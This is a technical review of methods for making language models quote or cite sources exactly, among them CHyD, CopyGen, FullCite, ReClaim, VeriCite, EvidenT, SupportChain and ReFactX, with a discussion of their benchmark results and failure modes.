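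About a quarter of the aircraft questions have no answer in the source, and the prompt told the models to write "No answer" in such cases. The precision and recall that Signé and colleagues report imply that models with CHyD still answered roughly 45 to 80 percent of these questions, although the paper describes the models' ability to decline as strong. The figures were similar without the mask, so it neither caused the problem nor reduced it, since a model can always find something to quote even when it shouldn't answer.

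For short factual answers, a much simpler system may be enough. Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small model that only marks where an answer starts and ends in the source. On the aircraft questions with a single passage, it scored 66.2 percent exact match, compared with 40.0 percent for the best model with CHyD, and took 4 milliseconds per question. It had an advantage because it was trained on an earlier version of the collection these questions came from. On MedMCQA, where picking the answer requires some medical knowledge, it scored only 2.2 percent.

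### Where CHyD loses time

On MESAQA, answers took 6.0 to 6.6 seconds with CHyD and 1.6 to 2.5 seconds with SEMQA. On MedMCQA, the two were about equally fast.

The length of the source seems to explain most of this. With one passage per aircraft question, CHyD took 0.8 to 0.9 seconds and SEMQA 0.6 to 0.7. With the four additional passages, SEMQA took only slightly longer, but CHyD took 4.2 to 4.4 seconds. If those passages were of average length, the models had about 830 tokens of source text per question, the same as on MESAQA. The mask added a similar amount of time on both, about 3.5 seconds on the aircraft questions and just over 4 on MESAQA, even though MESAQA's answers could be twice as long.

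Judging from the figures, much of the delay seems to come from building the suffix tree, which the program rebuilds for every question, although Signé and colleagues write that the delay grows with the number of quotations. If so, most of the delay is probably avoidable. Well-known algorithms build a suffix tree in time proportional to the length of the text, and 830 tokens is very little text for a computer. For a manual that rarely changes, an operator could build the tree once and keep it.

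### Knowing when to stop

CHyD's quotations are usually a few words long. Other uses require a model to copy a whole contract clause or a block of program code, and a single wrong character can spoil the result. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Copying Is Hard* that models make two main kinds of error in such tasks. They drift, replacing a token with a similar one in the middle of the text, or they overrun, continuing to copy after the requested text has ended. In one test, a model copying a long random key wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", but copied everything around it correctly. Models also sometimes stop too soon. One model was asked for a full description of a laboratory procedure and stopped after the first sentence.

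The team's system, CopyGen, adds three small neural networks to an ordinary model and leaves the model itself unchanged. They make three decisions.

**When to copy.** A program measures how many of the latest tokens in the output appear in the same order in the source. Once at least five match, the first network decides whether to start copying. This minimum prevents a chance match on a common word from starting a copy.

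The second network predicts how many more tokens the model should copy, and the program proposes that many tokens from the source. If the proposal is too long, the next step shortens it.

**How much to accept.** The model reads the proposed text and computes its scores at every position. For each token, the program calculates a margin:

margin = score of the source token − highest score of any other token

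A positive margin means the model would have chosen the source token anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that correctly copied tokens mostly have large positive margins. Drift tends to occur where the margin is slightly below zero, and overruns where it is slightly above. The third network therefore uses the model's internal state at each position to raise or lower the margin by up to 8 points. The program accepts tokens until the corrected margin is no longer positive.

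Suppose a user asks for the exact text of the valve warning, which in the manual precedes the sentence "Record the pressure." The model has written "The valve must not be", which makes five matching tokens, and CopyGen proposes the next six:

| Proposed token | Margin | Correction | Corrected margin | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opened | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | yes |
| above | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | yes |
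| 40 | −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | yes |
| bar | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 | yes |
| full stop | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | yes |
| Record | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | no |

Without corrections, the model would have replaced "40" with another number. If it had got past that point, it would have continued into the next sentence. Adding the same amount to every margin can't solve both problems, because an amount large enough to preserve "40" also makes the overrun more likely. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin with Qwen3 8B, exact match on their three realistic tasks rose from 58.0 to 59.5 percent, whereas the learned corrections raised it to 72.9 percent.

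To train the third network, they used texts in which the correct start and end of the copy are known. Most tokens in such texts are easy, so they gave each one a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + exp(y × margin))

Here y is 1 for a token that belongs in the copy and −1 for a token beyond its end. In the example, the weights would be 0.002 for "opened", 0.60 for "40" and 0.62 for "Record", so training concentrates on the two difficult decisions. Without this weighting, average exact match fell by 10 to 16 points, depending on the model.

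### What CopyGen gained

Zhang and colleagues built a test with four kinds of text: contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, blocks of Python code, and random strings that look like security keys. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the requested text exactly, apart from minor differences in whitespace. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, averaged over Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 8B.

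| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 59 |
| LLMA | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 | 282 |
| Copying mask | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 | 85 |
| Copy the longest match | 0.0 | 12.4 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 26.3 | not reported |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 | 901 |

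LLMA, an earlier method, also proposes text from the source but accepts only what the model would have written anyway. It is faster than the model alone but makes the same mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the corrections from CopyGen, its accuracy also fell to about the level of the model alone. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from the corrections, while copying in large pieces makes the system fast.

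On code, however, both simple copying rules beat CopyGen on average, mainly because CopyGen barely helped Qwen3 4B. That model scored 55.0 percent with CopyGen and 84.3 percent with the mask.

CopyGen also needs suitable training examples. When trained for Qwen3 8B on articles and code, it was no more accurate on contracts than the model alone. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself on the same training examples, improved accuracy far more, raising average exact match from 51.9 to 91.3 percent. Adding CopyGen brought this to 95.2 percent. Someone who can retrain a model would probably do better to fine-tune it first and add CopyGen mainly for speed.

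### Why the mask scored zero on contracts

The contract task asks for clauses in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Each clause is a string between quotation marks. The string can't contain an actual line break, so the writer has to use a backslash and the letter n instead. In one of the paper's examples, the contract has the heading "10.12. CHOICE OF LAW." on one line and the clause on the next, so the correct answer has these two characters between them, even though they appear nowhere in the contract.

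Zhang and colleagues attribute the mask's complete failure to the JSON strings without going into detail, but line breaks are probably a large part of the problem. JSON writes a line break as a backslash followed by an n, so a mask that permits only the source's own characters blocks the correct answer at the first line break. CopyGen can handle this case because it only proposes copied text. It can copy the heading, let the model write the backslash and the n, and resume copying once the model has written five matching tokens of the clause.

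CHyD would have similar trouble. Its mask would also forbid the backslash needed to encode a line break inside a quotation. Its trigger is an opening square bracket, which starts a list in JSON and in Python, so writing an ordinary list would switch the model into quotation mode. Special tokens for quotations, which Signé and colleagues propose for other reasons, would fix the trigger but not the line breaks. To fix those, the program would have to convert the source to JSON before building the suffix tree.

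Even with CopyGen, the three models copied fewer than a quarter of the contract answers correctly. Fine-tuning alone raised this to 95 percent, which suggests that many of the failures had more to do with the expected format than with copying.

### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues gave the same tasks to three models that they call frontier models, without CopyGen:

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings | Average |
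|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3 8B with CopyGen | 34.8 | 86.2 | 96.5 | 90.4 | 77.0 |

GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small, cheap models from 2025, so only DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result is useful evidence about strong models, and the test did not include the strongest ones of late 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied random strings almost perfectly without help, but it had more trouble with articles and contracts, where a model has to work out which text to copy and where it ends. Better models may therefore stop drifting from the source on their own before they stop misjudging the boundaries of a quotation.

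With CopyGen, the three smaller models all beat DeepSeek after fine-tuning. But they had been trained on hundreds of examples of each task, while the larger models received only the instructions.

### Boundaries that nobody specified

CopyGen learns to stop at the end point specified in a request. The requests in the test identify the text precisely, by a clause's heading or a passage's opening words. A technician who asks whether a valve may be opened doesn't specify a passage, so the model has to choose one, and CopyGen isn't trained to do that.

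CopyGen would not prevent the clipped quotation either. "Be opened above 40 bar" is five words, so if each word is one token, the model would finish the misleading part before CopyGen could begin to copy.

A stricter version of CHyD might help more if it allowed a quotation to begin only at the start of a sentence and end only after a full stop. The model would then have to quote the whole warning, including "must not". Neither team tested such a rule. It would make answers clumsier, since a model could no longer quote a single number or name within its own sentence. It would also fail if the next sentence of the manual contained an exception.

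### Why checking slows CHyD while copying speeds up CopyGen

A language model needs a new run for each token it writes, but it can compute its scores for every position in existing text in a single run. CHyD uses the source only to limit the model's choices, so it still needs a run for every token, plus the program's work on the suffix tree. CopyGen gives the model a long stretch of source text to check in a single run. For a clause of 150 tokens, CHyD needs about 150 runs, while CopyGen may need only six, five for the opening tokens and one for the rest.

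CopyGen speeds up generation more when the copied passages are longer. Its average of 901 tokens per second is high largely because it reached 2,677 on random strings. On the three realistic tasks, it averaged about 309, roughly five times the speed of the models alone. On code, where the model also has to write an explanation, it reached only 91. Zhang and colleagues also ran CopyGen with Qwen3 8B in vLLM, a widely used program for running models efficiently, which is already much faster without CopyGen. There, CopyGen made the realistic tasks about three times as fast on average, but code only 1.2 times as fast. It would do little to speed up CHyD's aircraft questions, where a typical quotation is a name or a date.

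Signé and colleagues suggest combining their mask with fast copying. For long quotations, this should be possible without weakening the guarantee. After the first few words of a quotation, usually only one place in the source still matches. From then on, the model can choose only the next source token or the closing bracket at each step. A program could run the model once over the rest of the passage and end the quotation at the first position where the bracket scores higher than the next source token. With greedy decoding, this would produce the same quotation that CHyD now writes one token at a time.

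## Attaching checked evidence to every claim with FullCite

CHyD guarantees that quotations are exact, but it doesn't make a model quote evidence for each thing it says. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, describe a system that does. In FullCite, which they released in June 2026, the model follows every claim with the identifier of a document and a "snippet", a stretch of text copied from that document. An answer about the valve might read:

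Keep the valve closed above 40 bar. {doc_id: 2, snippet: The valve must not be opened above 40 bar.}

The FullCite paper compares three ways of getting a model to write in this format. Restricting the model as it writes usually produced better evidence than instructions alone, but letting it write freely and then correcting its snippets did slightly better still.

### Three versions of FullCite

The simplest version only gives the model instructions, and no program checks whether it follows them.

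The constrained version uses a finite-state automaton, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state depending on what it reads. The state determines which tokens the model may write next:

| State | What the model may write | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | any text | the start of a citation |
| Document | the identifier of a document it received | a complete identifier |
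| Snippet | only text that continues an exact copy from that document | the end of the citation, which leads back to "claim" |

The snippet state resembles CHyD's quotation mode, except that the model can quote only from the document it has already named. If it named the wrong document, it cannot quote the right sentence. A snippet must have between 20 and 512 characters, which rules out quoting a single word. The clipped quotation "be opened above 40 bar" would still pass, because it has 22 characters.

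If an attempt fails, the program restarts the whole answer, up to three times, and raises the temperature by 0.5 each time. The program divides every token's score by the temperature before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. The first attempt uses 0.7 and the last would use 2.2. For the opening "So long and thanks for", going from 0.7 to 2.2 would raise the probability of "that" from 5 to 16 percent. A higher temperature makes the new attempt more likely to differ from the failed one, but it also makes the claims more random, and no mask restricts them. If every attempt fails, the program replies that it cannot answer from the documents.

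The program seems to abandon some answers when the model writes a wrong word in a snippet, instead of making it choose a permitted one. One of the paper's examples describes a restart at the first word that departs from the source. A strict mask would never allow that word, so retries should only be necessary for other problems, such as an answer that reaches its length limit in the middle of a citation.

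In that example, a document about schools says that "culturally responsible learning environments" affirm students' value. The model copied the sentence almost perfectly but wrote "responsive", which was probably what the document's author meant. The third version of FullCite handles such cases by alignment. It lets the model finish, then looks in the named document for the passage most similar to the snippet, and substitutes that passage if the similarity is at least 0.7. The measure is the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of words:

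J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here each sentence has 14 different words and they share 13, so the similarity is 13/15, or 0.87, and the program restores "responsible".

Alignment corrects the snippet but not the claim. Suppose a model writes "Do not open the valve above 60 bar" and supports it with a snippet that also says 60. Of the ten words that appear in the snippet or the manual's sentence, eight appear in both, so the program changes the snippet's 60 to the manual's 40. The claim still says 60. A technician who checks that the snippet is in the manual but doesn't compare it with the claim will miss the contradiction.

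### What the experiment found

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 580 questions from ASQA, 678 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 1,519 questions from ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. BioASQ includes the exact passages that experts marked as evidence. For the other two datasets, the team had GPT-5.4-mini mark the evidence and then reviewed it by hand.

Snippet F1 measures how well a model's snippets match the marked evidence. An F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both are high. "Similarity" measures how close each snippet is in meaning to its claim, using a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

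| Model and questions | Snippet F1: prompted | Constrained | Aligned | Similarity: prompted | Constrained | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ASQA | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 | 56.6 | 51.6 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, BioASQ | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 64.9 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 | 64.6 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Gemma, ASQA | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 69.4 | 76.1 | 71.9 |
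| Gemma, ExpertQA | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

The constraint helped in five of the six cases but lowered Gemma's snippet F1 on BioASQ by 8 points. Alignment beat the constraint in all six, though by only 0.1 points for Gemma on BioASQ. Some of the gain over prompting comes from citing more often. Models given only instructions often left out citations, and in about 13 percent of BioASQ cases they named the right document without giving a snippet.

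Yeginbergen and colleagues conclude that better evidence comes with lower similarity between claims and snippets. That is true for Qwen, but Gemma's similarity rose on two of the three sets. A fall in similarity is also hard to interpret, because a prompted model can invent a snippet that repeats its claim almost word for word. Nor does high similarity mean that a snippet supports a claim. "The valve may be opened above 40 bar" and "The valve must not be opened above 40 bar" would probably get a high score, even though they contradict each other.

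A much simpler method has Gemma write an answer without citations and then searches the documents for the sentences that match it best. Its snippet F1 was higher than that of any version of FullCite on ASQA (75.1) and ExpertQA (32.7), but only 16.8 on BioASQ. Because the search comes after the answer, the citations don't affect what Gemma writes.

### Refusals and wrong answers

On ASQA, the constrained version of FullCite refused to answer 56.6 percent of questions and the aligned version 41.7 percent, compared with 0.2 percent for prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues suspect that some documents contain no explicit statement to copy, although they had already removed about 350 questions for that reason.

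The paper doesn't break down refusals by model, but the refusal rates fit Gemma's results if each refusal scored zero. Gemma's F1 for choosing documents on ASQA was 53.2 with alignment and 39.4 with the constraint. Dividing each by the share of questions answered gives about 91 in both cases. The same calculation for snippet F1 gives 72 with alignment and 69 with the constraint. If this reading is right, the constraint made Gemma refuse more often but hardly affected its choice of evidence.

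Enforcing citations also lowered the scores for correct answers on yes-or-no questions. In BioASQ, prompted models cited a source for only 36 percent of these questions. The constraint raised this to 90 percent, but the score for correct answers fell from 81.8 to 63.9. In ExpertQA, that score fell from 60.7 to 38.5. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the prompted version's higher scores to its missing citations. This doesn't seem to explain the drop, because leaving out a citation doesn't make a "yes" correct.

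### Which documents the models cite

Each BioASQ question came with five documents, and 81.8 percent of the prompted models' citations were to the first two. If the models had cited all five equally, this would have been 40 percent. With the constraint, the share was 83.9 percent. The constraint did not help because its automaton accepts any valid identifier.

Yeginbergen and colleagues link this to earlier findings that models neglect the middle of long inputs. The first documents may also have been more useful. The team reports no test with the documents in a different order, so the experiment doesn't rule this out. A developer could shuffle the documents and check whether the model still cites the same ones.

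The team also had GPT-5.4 rate how well each snippet supported its claim and how relevant it was, both on a five-point scale. All three versions got high average scores for support and slightly lower ones for relevance, and alignment did best. Two of the researchers also rated 50 of Gemma's aligned citations. When they disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.4, the scores were mostly one point apart.

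These ratings cover only the citations that a model produced, so a version that refuses half the questions can still do well. The scale is also slightly odd, because a claim that leaves out some of the snippet's points gets a 4, for good support, even though the snippet may support it completely. A claim gets a 3 when the snippet leaves out part of it, which matters more to a reader.

### ReClaim writes the evidence first

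With FullCite, the model writes a claim and then looks for evidence. By the time it reaches the snippet, the program can no longer change the claim. If the model has written "Above 40 bar the seal fails" and the manual contains nothing about the seal, a mask can only make the model copy some other sentence, such as the pressure warning. This misattached quotation is harder to detect than an invented one because a search of the manual will find it.

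*Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ReClaim, a system that reverses the order. The model first copies one or more sentences from the passages, then writes a claim based on them, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A program joins the claims to form the answer and keeps the copied sentences as citations.

A prefix tree enforces the copying. Unlike CHyD's suffix tree, it contains only complete sentences, so a quotation must start and end where a sentence does. This prevents the clipped quotations that CHyD and FullCite both allow.

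Xia and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on about 13,200 examples. One copy picks the evidence and receives the full context. The other writes the claims and receives only the evidence chosen so far and the earlier claims. It therefore can't take a fact from a passage that the answer doesn't cite, though it can still add something it learned in training.

They compared this with a single trained model that does both jobs and always receives all the passages. The table shows the percentage of claims that an entailment model classified as supported by their citations.

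| System | Model | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | Llama 2 7B | 53.3 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
| ReClaim, two trained models | Llama 2 7B | 89.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| ReClaim, instructions only, no mask | Llama 3 8B | 77.7 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| ReClaim, one trained model | Llama 3 8B | 68.2 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| ReClaim, two trained models | Llama 3 8B | 92.1 | 89.9 | 90.1 |

Both trained versions with Llama 3 used the mask, and all their quotations matched the source exactly. However, the evidence supported about 69 percent of the claims in the version with one model and about 91 percent in the version with two. The mask ensured that the evidence existed, but whether it supported the claim still depended on the models' predictions, and so on how well they had learned to choose evidence and keep to it.

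The version without a mask copied only about three quarters of its evidence exactly. Its support scores may be too high, because the entailment model compared each claim with the evidence as generated, including any invented text.

Xia and colleagues used the same entailment model to remove poorly supported examples from the training data and to grade the results. ReClaim may therefore have learned some of that model's mistakes, which these scores wouldn't reveal, so human ratings would be a better test.

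Keeping to the evidence made some answers less complete. On ExpertQA, ReClaim's answers covered 14.0 percent of the reference claims, compared with 20.2 percent for the untrained Llama 3 8B with ordinary citations. Another variant, in which an untrained model summarized each piece of evidence separately, raised support to between 94 and 98 percent, but on ASQA the share of reference answers in the output fell from 53.5 to 33.0 percent. ReClaim also writes its evidence out in full, which often more than doubles the length of its output and the user's wait.

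In FullCite's tests, ReClaim with Qwen found better evidence than the constrained version of FullCite on all three sets of questions, by 3 points on ASQA and 27 on BioASQ. With Gemma, ReClaim did better on ASQA but worse on the other two. These results may not apply to the original ReClaim, because Yeginbergen and colleagues describe it as writing the claim before the evidence, while Xia and colleagues say it writes the evidence first.

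### Checking the draft with an entailment model

Some systems check text between calls to the model instead of changing how it decodes. They work with models whose token scores are hidden, and they can test meaning as well as wording.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, check support before writing the final answer. Their system has three stages:

1. The model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model deletes every sentence that its cited passages don't support.
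2. The model judges whether each passage is useful and, if so, answers the question from that passage alone. The entailment model again deletes unsupported sentences, and a program labels the rest with the passage's number.
3. The model combines the surviving sentences into a final answer, with instructions to keep their meaning and their citations.

With five passages, this takes up to 12 calls to the model, plus the entailment checks. Averaged over four sets of questions, it raised citation F1 by 6 to 12 points for each of five models compared with ordinary prompting, while correctness changed by less than a point.

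With Llama 3 8B on ASQA, the checks improved the citations but did not make the answers more correct. When Qian and colleagues removed only the checks, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, slightly below ordinary prompting, while correctness stayed at 41.6.

The FullCite paper also compares different checkers on 200 questions. Citation F1 was 80.1 with the entailment model, 73.0 when Llama checked its own sentences, and 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. The lower score for self-checking supports the objection that Self-RAG shouldn't rely on one network to both write and grade its output.

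The last stage is the weak point because no program checks the final answer. Every sentence that entered that stage had passed the entailment model, but citation recall on ASQA was only 81.1 percent. The language model probably lost some support when it merged sentences and citations. Running the entailment model again on the final text would be an obvious addition.

### Checking the evidence before answering

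EvidenT, a system from the financial data company Bloomberg, answers employees' questions from internal documents. Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026) built it after a trial in which an ordinary RAG assistant invented web addresses and cited documents that didn't contain the facts it stated.

In EvidenT, a model extracts relevant passages and gives the address of each one's source. A program then splits each passage into overlapping sequences of five words and calculates what share of them occurs in that source. If the share is above 0.7, the program keeps the passage. If the share is lower but not zero, it keeps only the part that matches. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents for the passage and corrects the address if it finds it there, or discards the passage if it doesn't. The model then writes the answer from what remains.

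This takes about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for ordinary RAG. The second call adds little time because the model reads a few short passages instead of whole documents.

Matching words can fail when a single word matters. Suppose the model extracts "The valve must be opened above 40 bar", leaving out "not". Only one of its four five-word sequences is in the manual, so the program cuts the passage to "be opened above 40 bar", a clipped quotation that matches the manual but omits "must not". In a longer passage, the mistake could remain. Leaving out one word near the middle of a 30-word passage affects only 4 of 25 sequences, so the share that match is 0.84 and the program keeps the passage unchanged. FullCite's alignment would at least restore the missing "not".

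Kabra and colleagues tested EvidenT on about 500 real questions. With Llama 3.3 70B, 93 percent of its answers cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient, compared with 73 percent for ordinary prompting. They also report a hallucination rate of zero, but they counted only citations to addresses that the search had not returned, so an answer that misread a retrieved document would not count as a hallucination.

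About 98 percent of the ten-word sequences in EvidenT's answers appear in the cited documents, compared with around 30 percent for ordinary prompting. Because its answers stay so close to the sources, EvidenT is suitable for looking up a company policy but less suitable for questions that require synthesis.

### Quoting a sentence at every step

Systems that tie each claim to one passage have difficulty with questions that need facts from several documents. *SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) has a model split such a question into steps. For each step, the model retrieves eight passages, copies one sentence as evidence, marks whether that sentence states the answer or only implies it, and gives a short answer. It then uses that answer in the next step.

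A program runs the chain several times and estimates the reliability r of each run from 16 features, such as whether the quotations are exact and whether the last step agrees with the final answer. It groups runs with the same answer and gives each group the support score

S = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) …

Two runs with a reliability of 0.3 each combine to 0.51, which is lower than the 0.8 of a single run. Majority voting would have picked the two weaker runs.

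On MuSiQue, SupportChain with a 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.0 for word overlap with the correct answer. The same model scored 40.7 when it simply read the five best passages. SupportChain needed 17 model calls per question instead of one, but stopping when the support score was high enough cut this to about nine without lowering the overlap.

Without any mask, the model copied 95 to 99 percent of its quotations exactly. In one run, it answered incorrectly even though every quotation was exact. The question was whom the leader visiting the homeland of Steven Spielberg's grandparents met on November 22. The model correctly identified the homeland as Ukraine, then quoted a sentence about an upcoming meeting between Pope John Paul II and the Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev. It mistook the pope for the visitor and answered "Gorbachev". The visitor was Gorbachev, so the answer should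 have been the pope. Two other runs got it right and had slightly higher reliability, so the program returned the correct answer.

This kind of mistake was common. On Gu's 500 MuSiQue development questions, the search missed the necessary passage in 5 percent of cases, while in 33 percent the model had the passage but failed to get the right answer from it. Removing the quotation features from the reliability estimate also made no significant difference to the final scores. Since the model already copies this well, a mask would correct few copying errors.

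### Pointers instead of quotations

A model can give the location of its evidence instead of copying the text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers this as a feature for developers. According to its documentation page, *Citations*, the system divides each document into sentences, and the model cites one or more consecutive sentences. A program then extracts the cited text. For a document that contains only the valve warning, the citation would point to characters 0 to 42, and the user would see the whole sentence, including "not".

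The quotation can't contain a copying error because the model never writes it. It uses no output tokens, unlike ReClaim's evidence. The location can be less precise for PDF files, where it is a range of pages, and the feature can't cite scanned pages that have no extractable text.

In a May 2026 version of the page, Anthropic guaranteed that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". This guarantee covers the location of the quoted text but not whether the text supports the claim, so a quotation can still be attached to the wrong claim. On the current page, Anthropic also warns developers who extract data, such as a limit and a unit, that the system does not guarantee a value or a citation for each field. If a developer asks for only JSON, the response may contain few or no citations.

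Cohere, another company that sells language models, lets developers choose when the model adds citations. Cohere's *RAG Citations* explains that the default "accurate" mode writes the whole answer first and then adds citations, while "fast" mode adds them during writing and matches them to sources slightly less precisely. The character positions in these citations mark which part of the answer a document supports. They don't show where in the document the support appears, so a reader checking a claim against a long manual still has to find the sentence.

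## Writing only facts that are in Wikidata with ReFactX

Self-RAG, CHyD and FullCite take their evidence from documents. *ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, instead. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Danny Boyle, date of birth, 1956-10-20". The model looks up facts by writing them. Whenever it requests a fact, a mask allows only text that matches one of 800 million facts from Wikidata, so the model can't invent a fact at these points. But in tests it left many questions unanswered, and it sometimes drew wrong conclusions from real facts.

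### Looking up a fact by writing it

A program turns each triple into a line of text, replacing Wikidata's identifiers with readable names. It uses the title of the English Wikipedia article if one exists. Otherwise, it adds a short description to the name, as in "Jane Hajduk (American actress)", because several people can share a name. The program then splits each line into tokens and adds the tokens to a prefix tree, in which facts that begin the same way share the start of their path. De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, had already used a prefix tree to make a model called GENRE write only the titles of existing Wikipedia articles.

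The prompt instructs the model to plan its answer, to write "Fact:" whenever it needs evidence, and to reply "I don't know." if it finds none. The program switches the mask on when it detects "Fact:" and off when the fact is complete, so the model writes everything else freely.

In the paper's main example, someone asks when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born:

1. The model writes a plan, which is to find the director and then the director's date of birth.
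2. It writes "Fact:" and, under the mask, the fact that the film's director is Danny Boyle.
3. It writes "Fact:" again and begins with "Danny Boyle". Its most probable next word is "born", but no stored fact continues that way, because Wikidata calls this relation "date of birth". The mask leaves "date" and "given" (as in "given name"), and the model picks "date".
4. It completes the fact with 1956-10-20.
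5. With the mask off, it gives the answer.

In the fourth step, the mask rules out almost every alternative. If the tree contains one date of birth for Boyle, the mask allows only the digits of that date, so the model writes the right year even if it would otherwise have written a different one. Without the mask, the same model got the date wrong.

ReFactX needs no search system, but the model has to supply the beginning of a fact. It can find a film's director because that fact starts with the film's name, but it can't find Danny Boyle's films by starting from his name, which comes at the end of those facts.

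### Fitting 800 million facts on a disk

Pozzi and colleagues built ReFactX's index from a copy of Wikidata dated December 11, 2024. They kept the statements that Wikidata ranks highest and left out qualifiers, which add details such as the start and end of a term of office. A fact in the index may therefore show that someone held an office but not when.

GENRE's tree of about 6 million titles takes up only 600 MB. The tree for 800 million facts was too large for the team's computer memory, so they stored it on disk in PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. In the simplest layout, each row holds one beginning of a fact and the tokens that can follow it, so a fact of 20 tokens would need 19 rows. Two changes reduce this:

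- If only one fact continues from a certain beginning, a single row holds the rest of that fact.
- Beyond a set length, for example seven tokens, one row holds the whole remaining branch of the tree. The program loads this branch into memory when the model reaches it. With a length of seven, 99 percent of the branches are smaller than 116 KB.

The finished index takes up 95 GB, or about 120 bytes per fact.

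The index works only for models with the same vocabulary, because it stores each token's number, not its text. "Slumdog" might be one token in one vocabulary and three in another, and token number 366 can stand for different text in each. Using models with three different vocabularies requires three indexes, or roughly 285 GB in total. The *ReFactX* dataset contains all the facts as plain text, so other developers don't have to process Wikidata themselves, but they still have to build an index for their model.

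In early trials, models often wrote the same fact repeatedly. To prevent this, the index also stores how many unused facts start with each beginning. In one example, a model lists countries that use the euro. The tree has 26 such facts, two of them for countries that start with "S". After the model writes "Slovakia", the count for "S" drops from 2 to 1, and "Slovenia" is the only "S" country left. After the model writes "Slovenia", the count is zero, so the mask forbids "S" and the model has to choose from the other 24 facts.

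### More precise answers, but fewer of them

Pozzi and colleagues tested ReFactX on four sets of questions. They took 200 questions each from three public sets:

- Mintaka has many kinds of question, including counts and superlatives.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA mostly requires comparing facts or combining them in several steps.
- WebQSP has general questions that people originally matched to Freebase, another knowledge graph.

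The fourth set, Bank, has 278 questions about topics such as company ownership. They come from a European central bank's private graph of about 10,000 triples, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. For comparison, the same models also answered with the same prompt but no mask, so they wrote the "facts" from memory.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B in percent. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were correct. Dividing accuracy by precision gives the share of questions it answered. The rest, under "no answer", include questions where the model said "I don't know" and questions where it reached the limit of 1,000 tokens.

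| Questions | Accuracy: no mask | Accuracy: ReFactX | Precision: no mask | Precision: ReFactX | No answer: no mask | No answer: ReFactX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.5 | 81.0 | 61.4 | 93.6 | 8 | 13 |
| Mintaka | 82.0 | 56.0 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 2 | 39 |
| WebQSP | 80.5 | 63.5 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 2 | 25 |
| Bank | 18.3 | 42.8 | 23.1 | 50.0 | 21 | 14 |

Precision rose on all four sets, as it did for the three other models. Accuracy rose on two sets and fell on the other two, where the models could already answer most questions correctly. On Mintaka, ReFactX reduced wrong answers from 16 to 5 percent of all questions, but also reduced correct answers from 82 to 56 percent. This is a net benefit only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good.

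Some of the gain in precision on Mintaka and WebQSP may come from the model skipping difficult questions. That can't explain the result on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the model also answered many more questions correctly. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether the answers were correct and could have favored its own, but a stricter comparison of exact wording also showed a gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 43.0 to 64.0 percent.

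Pozzi and colleagues observed that the model sometimes used the facts to support an answer it had already memorized, which resembles post-rationalization. In other cases, the facts corrected what it had memorized, as with a question about where the politician Rick Santorum went to high school.

ReFactX did worst on questions that require a complete list. To count the films that Danny Boyle directed, for example, a model would have to find every one and stop once the list is complete. Llama answered 14.3 percent of Mintaka's superlative questions correctly, and the two largest models scored below 10 percent on Bank's counting questions. For Bank, the team added a reversed copy of each fact so that the model could start from either end, but this did not solve the counting problem.

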